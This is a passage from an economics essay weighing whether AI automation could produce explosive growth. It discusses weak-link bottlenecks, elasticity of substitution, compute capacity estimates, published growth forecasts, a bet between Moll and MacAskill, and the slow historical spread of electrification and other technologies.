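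This range does not fully answer the objection. In their own example, a 10,000-fold rise means growth of less than 30% a year if it takes more than about 35 years, which is in the middle of the range. But the objection is weaker than it seems. Even if the rise took 80 years, growth would be 12% a year, four times today's rate, and if the economy reached that rate within a few years, that would be an abrupt economic transition.

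Erdil and Besiroglu's other reply is that a steady pace of automation does not produce steady growth. Suppose the economy needs every task, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and machines do each automated task in unlimited quantity. People then crowd into the fraction $f$ of tasks that remain. Each of those tasks gets $1/f$ times as much labor as before, and fewer tasks are left to hold output back, so output is multiplied by $1/f^2$. If machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, growth looks like this:

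| Tasks already automated | Output compared with the start | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 2% |
| 50% | 4 times | 4% |
| 90% | 100 times | 23% |
| 95% | 400 times | 56% |
| 98% | 2,500 times | 300% |

Growth would look ordinary for half a century, then rise sharply in the last decade. The growth rates near the end are too high because no machine can supply unlimited work, but the same pattern would appear with a limited amount. Automating the last tasks adds the most to output because by then only those tasks limit it.

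This argument depends on the last tasks being automated as quickly as the first. If they are harder, machines might take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. If that share is a twentieth, growth is a steady 11% and never explodes. Growth would reach 30% only if machines took over about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year, including the hardest ones. Erdil and Besiroglu still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

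### Many tasks together, or a few at a time

AI will master the hardest tasks quickly only if the improvements that help it with easy tasks also help with hard ones. Scores on standard tests suggest that many abilities improve together. Epoch AI found rapid and consistent gains during the year to mid-2025 in research-level mathematics, programming, understanding images and common-sense reasoning. On one set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 35% for a model released in July 2023 to 87% two years later.

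Overall progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026, above the trend for earlier models of its type.

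But a combined index hides differences between tasks, and the source of the recent speedup suggests they are large. The speedup came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. It is much harder to apply to managing a team, where results are slow to appear and people disagree about them.

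Prices are even more uneven. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level and the test. If two kinds of work cost the same to automate today and their costs fell at those two rates, one would cost 10,000 times as much as the other after two years. Those extremes would not last, but with a range this wide, applying a single rate of price decline to all work could be misleading.

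Mathematics is an example of how suddenly a field can change. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% to 25% between April and August 2026, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose AI use, but a sixfold rise in four months is hard to explain without a real change in how they work.

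Whole jobs have been harder to automate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capability index. One research organization's work is a narrow sample, but it is a better guide to Davidson's percentages than science questions are, because it includes the connections between tasks that make jobs hard to automate one task at a time.

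The evidence favors general improvement from very uneven starting points. In the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of machine ability as a rising sea, which Hanson also used, the water is rising almost everywhere, but over uneven land. How suddenly AI could take over the remaining tasks depends on why models still fail at them. If most failures have a common cause, such as losing track of the goal during a long assignment, fixing it would open many occupations to AI at once. If each occupation has its own obstacles, AI will take over occupations one at a time. Test scores don't show which is true, because a model gets the same low score either way.

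### Enough computers to run the workers

Even an AI able to do every task would change little if the world could run only a few copies. *Counting AGIs* notes that a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They assumed that matching a human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, which put the cost of hardware and electricity for one worker at about \$15,000. At that price, investing a fifth of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year even without better technology. But if a brain's work takes ten times as much computation, as some estimates suggest, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

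AI agents now do real work, so researchers can count them without guessing how much computation a brain performs. Li and Bye use the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of the best agents, working day and night, to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a model that needs less computing power, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

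These figures measure hours of work, not its quality. They also assume that the chips do nothing else, but developers need many of them for training and research, and data centers may not be ready when the chips arrive. Demand is uncertain too. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in \$2.6 trillion to \$5.3 trillion a year. Continued fivefold growth would bring the leading developers' revenue to only about \$1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many of the agents will go unused.

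Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May, that demand would soon outrun supply. It measures both in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing about 3.4-fold. Nvidia's newest chips in service at the end of 2025 could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second in answer to short requests, but only 500 million when each request came with as much background material as a long software project needs. A shortage is therefore most likely to affect the long assignments that would make AI most like an employee.

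When a model writes an answer, the chip running it often has to wait for data from memory, so a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. Li (2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The difference came largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

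These two rates fall on either side of the threshold calculated at the start of this section. If each unit of capacity does the same amount of useful work every year and AI output simply adds to human output, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test at 2.6-fold growth. At 4.6-fold it is fast, because output rises by only 38% in the four years before it doubles in a single year. Better models could raise the growth multiple by getting more useful work out of each chip, while larger models could lower it by needing more chips for each agent.

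The answer also depends on how much AI and human work complement each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between them, 4.6-fold growth in AI leads to a slow takeoff, in which output more than doubles over the four years before its first one-year doubling. The economy would still grow by an average of almost 24% a year during those four years.

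## How the tasks left to humans hold growth back

People will have to do whatever AI workers can't, no matter how many AI workers the world's computers can run. A *weak link* is a task that people still do slowly and that limits the value of everything machines do around it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has applied the idea to AI in several papers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do the calculations for a scientific test almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to test.

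Hanson's growth model mostly avoids this problem by setting the elasticity of substitution between jobs at 1. Many economists think it is well below 1, which is a major reason they expect AI to raise growth slowly.

### When every task is essential

Suppose that output requires many equally important tasks in fixed proportions, and that people do all of them at first. Machines then learn to do a share $s$ of the tasks in unlimited quantity and at no cost. The workers who used to do those tasks move to the ones that remain, so each remaining task gets $1/(1-s)$ times as much labor as before. Output rises by the same factor:

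$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. As *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* explains, if a quarter of a job can't go any faster, speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole job at most four times as fast.

Real tasks can substitute for one another a little. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$, output rises by a factor of $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ when the workers move, but by only $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ when they stay idle. These formulas follow from the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which sets $\sigma$ to 0.3.

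| Share of tasks that become free | Output with fixed proportions, workers move | Output with elasticity 0.3, workers move | Output with elasticity 0.3, workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 7.2 times |

When tasks must be done in fixed proportions, most of the gain from automation comes at the end. Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles output, but going from 50% to 99% multiplies it by another fifty. Output more than doubles every year if that second stage takes five years, and grows by about 8% a year on average if it takes fifty. The same weak links delay the large gains in both cases, but how gradual the acceleration is depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

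The gain from automation also depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If they stay idle and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, unlimited output from the automated tasks adds nothing to total output, because the remaining tasks get no extra labor. Jones and Tonetti use the formula for idle workers when they ask what would happen if machines did the cognitive half of all human work in unlimited quantity. That work accounts for about a third of US output, and with an elasticity of 0.3 the economy would grow by less than a fifth in total. If the idle half of the workforce instead doubled the labor available for the remaining human work, while the amount of other capital stayed the same, the gain would be about 48%.

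The elasticity matters at least as much. At an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple even if no workers moved. The gain from a small part of the economy, though, is small under almost any assumption. Software is about 2% of US output, and in Jones's example, infinite software makes the country only 2% richer.

### Steady automation and steady growth

Machines have taken over one task after another for two centuries, but growth in rich countries has hardly changed for most of that time. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest models of automation. In an early model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which has an elasticity of 1, long-run growth is $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the rate of technological progress and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that machines do. Raising that share from a third to a half should speed up growth by a third and give the owners of capital half of all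 income. For most of the twentieth century, neither growth nor capital's share trended upward.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain the steadiness with an elasticity below 1. If machines do a share $\beta$ of tasks, using capital $K$, and people do the rest, using labor $L$, output is

$$Y = A\left[\beta^{1-\rho}K^{\rho} + (1-\beta)^{1-\rho}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

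Automation increases the share of income that goes to machines, but capital accumulation reduces it. As capital accumulates, the things machines make become cheap, and people don't buy enough more of them to make up for the lower price, so spending shifts towards whatever people still make. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming is the clearest example, since its share of output and employment has fallen towards zero as machines have made it more productive.

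In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth is steady. Capital's share of income rises to about a third and stays there, so workers earn about two-thirds of all income even when they do almost none of the tasks. Their remaining work is expensive because it is essential and scarce.

The model shows how automation could go on for so long without speeding up growth, and that AI could continue this pattern. It can't show that AI will, because Aghion and colleagues chose the fraction of tasks that machines take over each year. They wrote that economists do not yet know enough to derive it.

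### Seventy years of American automation

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure that fraction. They had ChatGPT list many tasks that had been essential to an industry since the 1950s, then estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. The share for US private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

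Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official productivity data and found that machines get better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Most of the benefit of automating a task comes after a machine takes it over, because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster pace. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed.

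These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic" measurement. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

There is better evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly estimate elasticities of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those estimates also include firms switching tasks from people to machines. There is similar evidence from computers, whose share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as they became enormously more powerful and spread everywhere. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown.

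AI is not yet following that pattern. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) summarizes an article that finds the price of using language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold. The leading developers' revenue has still grown about fivefold a year, so AI's share of income is rising. But computers' share of income also rose during the late-1990s boom before it fell, and AI may be at the same early stage.

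To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps produce new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

| | AI continues past automation | Machines everywhere improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
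| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the left-hand column, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% of them to people forever. The strength of the feedback loop is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{people's own improvement} + x/(1-\sigma)}{\text{growth of output}}$$

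where $x$ is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth runs away. If it is below 1, growth settles at $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth. The computer version has a $\Phi$ of about 2. The version based on past automation has 0.95, only just short of runaway growth, and with population growing by 1% a year its growth rate would eventually reach 19%. It gets there so slowly that nobody alive today would see it.

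The dates in the right-hand column are too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual US rate. The pattern of acceleration is more informative. Growth takes twenty years to rise from 4% to 10%, then less than twenty more to pass every limit. Jones says that growth could explode, "but slowly". Although the acceleration starts slowly, its last stretch would be an abrupt economic transition.

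### How fast the human share would have to shrink

The same model shows how much faster automation would have to go. As long as capital's share of income stays steady, income per person grows at about

$$g \approx h + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $h$ covers everything else, including people getting better at their own tasks. In the data for US private business since 1950, $h$ was close to zero. With $h$ at zero and an elasticity of 0.3, each growth rate requires a particular speed of automation.

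| Growth in income per person | Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% |
| 4.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 100% | 38% |

Growth of 4.5% requires automation at nearly twice its historical rate of 1.7%. Growth of 30% requires about ten times that historical rate, and doubling the economy every year requires more than twenty times. These calculations assume that displaced workers find new jobs promptly and that there are enough machines, so the rates are closer to minimums than to forecasts.

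A burst of fast growth can come well before machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after that point, which is right for a lasting acceleration or a very large total gain. But if machines went from doing no tasks to doing 30% of them in two years, output would rise by 43%, or about 20% a year, even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. In the much more detailed simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth can similarly pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of them.

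*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with an elasticity of 0.2, reaches 13% by then. The reply attributes this slower growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. The growth equation suggests that the speed of automation could matter more, because raising the elasticity $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.5 only doubles $1/(1-\sigma)$, while that speed could plausibly change by a factor of ten.

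The reply is more convincing about that speed. It argues that the historical trend no longer applies, because about a decade ago AI moved from systems that did a single task to systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. If AI is general enough, automating the last human tasks may not require a separate invention for each, and the remaining weak links could disappear within a few years.

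Most of that case comes from work done on computers, but many of the remaining tasks are physical. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still rewire old buildings, run kindergarten classes and look after confused elderly patients at night. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030, arguing that robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power. It cites two research systems that handle objects with some dexterity, but an electrician's job requires far more. A ten-year delay in robotics would bring growth much closer to Jones's figures.

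Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the two camps disagree largely because economists believe in weak links. But someone who accepts all of Jones's equations can still expect explosive growth if they expect much faster automation.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas make the broadest case against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. They grant that standard growth theory allows AI to cause an economic explosion. Their argument is that five things would all have to be true:

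- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, so that messy jobs, personal services and scarce materials do not become the limit.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

A forecast is less likely to come true the more conditions it needs, but not all five of these are necessary. The last one isn't, because the one-year doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion* needs no improvement in technology. Assumption three requires less than it seems to, because owners who reinvest their profits can buy machines from one another even if ordinary consumers buy little. That leaves fast automation and continued spending on what AI makes, which are the conditions for escaping weak links. Weak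 links also matter for cyberattacks. As Jones notes, breaking a single essential link can do great damage, so an AI that is superhuman at programming could help an attacker disrupt the whole financial system long before AI makes everyone rich.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which is why they regard even their baseline of 4–5% as a massive change. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Thinking this way helps catch careless forecasts, since few people who forecast 15% growth have a hundredfold rise in mind. But it isn't evidence against such a rise, because today's incomes would have seemed just as absurd to somebody in 1700.

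Moll has put money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill \$40,000 if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time before the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him \$10,000. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because output is compared with its previous peak, and only humans count as persons. Three others have joined at the same odds, with \$50,000 against \$200,000.

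The bet is a limited measure of the disagreement. At four to one, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so both sides may think it is unlikely. Moll would also win if the explosion came in 2035, or if growth reached 12% in 2033, even though he and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

### From a tenth of a point to yearly doublings

Published growth forecasts differ far more than 15% and 5% do. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, while the investment manager ARK Invest considers 7% growth plausible. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey in which the median expert forecast was 2.5% a year.

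People who build AI expect much faster growth. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30% or more in the next decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. They also cite the economist Tom Cunningham's compendium of forecasts for 2025–2035, in which AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. Moll and Imas suspect that the insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work much faster than elsewhere. That may be true, but economists can make the opposite mistake by extrapolating from seventy years of data that contain almost no general-purpose AI.

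Differences in method explain little of the disagreement. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which uses the same formula with different inputs. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7.

The economic scenarios Anthropic published in September 2026 are a clearer example, because Jones helped write them. Korinek and colleagues use a weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.5 and vary how much work AI does, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

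| Scenario | US growth in 2030 | US output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32% higher |

Jones's name is therefore on two growth paths, one with 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other with 15.4% growth in 2030. Automated research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030 in all three of Anthropic's scenarios, so double-digit growth does not depend on automated research in those scenarios either.

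In the extreme scenario, weak links also affect wages. Pay in occupations that AI doesn't reach, such as construction, is 34% higher than it would have been without AI, while pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower. That gap should draw people from offices into manual work, but changing occupation takes time, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Output is therefore lower than it would be if workers could move immediately.

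Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. When they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario. These answers are better evidence of public opinion than of the future, but they imply growth of about 5%, roughly the baseline that Moll and Imas reached by a different method.

Current data can't yet distinguish the scenarios, because they differ little until after 2027. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, and they attribute the recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported.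 The accompanying stock market boom roughly doubles the effect by encouraging people to spend. All of this is extra demand, which could vanish if share prices fell, and it doesn't show how much work AI can do.

### Services people want from people

Some weak links may last because customers prefer that a person do the work. A machine that plays the piano perfectly might still not replace a concert by a human pianist, and Jones thinks people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people. If so, they may spend more of their income on such things as they get richer.

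This could keep measured growth low even in a highly automated economy. Suppose machine-made goods account for 10% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while human services account for the other 90% and grow by 0.5%. Weighted by spending, total output grows by only about 5.5%, so Moll would still win his bet.

Concerts and kindergartens would slow measured growth in this example but not the factories, because steel mills and chip plants don't need them as inputs. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* makes this point about dementia care and sport, which it concedes machines may never take over. A shortage of electricians could slow the factories too, because if people still have to wire every new power plant and data center, the machines can't multiply faster than the electricians can work.

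### Land, minerals and energy

Automation can't create land, or move it between tasks the way it can move workers. The formula for workers who stay idle therefore also applies to land, with land replacing the unchanged tasks. If natural resources earn 5% of income, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, and their supply stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise at most twentyfold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3.

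A twentyfold rise is more than four doublings, so the economy could go through an abrupt transition before reaching the limit. A 3.6-fold rise is less than two doublings, so the limit would stop an explosion soon after it began. But the calculation understates how much the economy could grow, because the supply of natural resources isn't fixed. New mines can open, deserts can hold solar panels, and better methods can get more from each hectare or ton. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out.

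Extracting materials and turning them into equipment takes time even when the materials are plentiful, and solar power is among the slowest industries to pay for itself. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* projects that energy will replace human labor as the main limit on growth after 2030. An energy limit would rule out an economy that doubles every few weeks, but growth could still be many times faster than today.

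## How long firms take to adopt AI

Weak links, land and energy limit what an economy can produce once firms use machines wherever machines can do the work. Firms often took decades to adopt earlier technologies that fully. If AI follows the same course, even very fast progress in the laboratory could affect the economy slowly.

### From a capable model to higher output

A firm can't depend on a system just because the system can sometimes do a task. The task lengths that Sarma and colleagues cite are for a 50% success rate, and few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute it works. If it completes tasks of length $L$ half the time, the length it can complete with probability $p$ is

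$$L_p = L\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The task length for 99% reliability is about one sixty-ninth of $L$. A system that finishes eight-hour tasks half the time therefore reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. If task lengths keep doubling every seven months, reaching 99% on eight-hour tasks will take another three and a half years. Real failures are less regular than this calculation assumes, and people can catch some of them by checking the work. But a system can plausibly look ready for a job years before it can do that job unsupervised.

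Good test results don't guarantee that a system will work elsewhere. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about the case for slow adoption, gives the example of a tool that the medical-records company Epic built to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

A hospital with an AI tool that works still has to change its routines. It must connect the tool to patient records, decide which alerts a nurse should act on, and train the staff. Much of the knowledge this takes is in employees' heads, because organizations rarely write down everything they do. The hospital may also need new equipment, approval from a regulator, and an agreement about who is liable when the tool is wrong. A better model does little to shorten most of these steps.

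### Electric motors in American factories

Factory electrification shows how long reorganization can take. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

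Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some factories began to use a separate motor and a short shaft for each group of machines. A few put a motor on every machine, but most engineers still advised against this except for the largest machines.

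Better motors alone saved little money. Using electric motors to drive machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Factories gained far more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. They could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the shafts had been. A professor who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

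Even so, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve,

$$Y(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $Y$ is the share of users, $t_0$ is the date when the share reaches half, and $k$ sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes $2\ln 9/k$ years. The factory figures for 1909 and 1929 give a $k$ of about 0.12, or roughly 37 years.

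David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the 1920s, when investment was strong, firms built new plants designed around individual motors. The ratio of manufacturing output to the labor and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades. From 1919 to 1929, this ratio grew by more than 5% a year, and its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

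Productivity growth therefore jumped more than fivefold after the technology had been spreading for over thirty years. Slow adoption delayed the gains but didn't spread them evenly over those years. Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages relative to other prices were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged employers to use labor more efficiently. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. Productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, which is far too slow to be an abrupt economic transition.

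### How quickly other technologies arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covered 31 technologies, including more recent ones, and found an average lag of 41 years, though lags varied widely.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before a country adopted it |
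|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies have spread much faster than older ones, but solar power and electric cars have not. AI software could therefore spread as quickly as the internet did, while robots take as long as cars did.

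These lags measure when a technology reached a country, which can be long before firms reorganized around it. American factories started using electric motors almost as soon as power was for sale, but took more than forty years to finish the change. *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency, WIPO, describes 4G as having spread around the world in two years, based on an estimate that covers 32 countries and counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues also find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

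### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's effects to arrive about as quickly as those of earlier inventions. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

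They separate four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns these into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider change in organizations, laws and habits that makes the product valuable. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage to a measure: benchmarks for invention, studies of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for adoption, and economic statistics for diffusion. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention.

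*Lab vs. Life* explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slow. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling knowledge, which language models do very well, and tests little of what lawyers do all day. Developers also need experience from real use to improve their systems. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in three hours because it could practice against itself. Self-driving cars took decades because each version had to gather data safely on real roads.

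Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Only 20% of adults had adopted personal computers three years after they went on sale, but computers were expensive and a chatbot is cheap to try. Measured by hours of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

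The comparison with self-driving cars is strongest for work where mistakes are dangerous and practice has to happen in the real world. It's weaker for programming, where a computer can test most attempts in seconds. The forecast is partly a recommendation, because Narayanan and Kapoor think firms and governments should choose to keep people supervising AI systems. If many firms choose otherwise, adoption will be faster than they predict. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that systems are less reliable than benchmarks suggest and that diffusion is slow in safety-critical work, but argues that the essay still understates AI's impact.

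Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. Their 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization that would study the possibility of AI automating AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change.

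The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and many defenders of existing institutions only the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. For example, even if AI discovers drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years. They start from this obstacle and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster.

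This position is better than treating every delay as permanent, but it makes it less certain that adoption will take decades. Old factories had to wear out or become unprofitable before firms replaced them, whereas a government can change a rule on drug trials in a day. If several such rules are all that prevents firms from using systems that already work, a reform could let firms adopt years of accumulated progress at once.

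### Replacing workers instead of helping them

Hanson's distinction between computers that help workers and machines that replace them also matters for how quickly firms can adopt AI.

An illustrator with a new drawing program has to learn it, change old habits, and find out which jobs it suits. The illustrator may keep getting more out of it for years. But if AI can produce pictures that a publisher is happy to print, the publisher can stop hiring illustrators the same day, because nobody has to learn a new way of drawing.

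The same could happen with a system that works like a remote employee. Firms already give people instructions, send them files and check their work. A firm doesn't have to redesign itself to use a system that can fit into those arrangements. If the system can also learn the firm's unwritten habits, it could take over a job much as a new recruit does. Unlike a recruit, it could pass what it learned to any number of copies.

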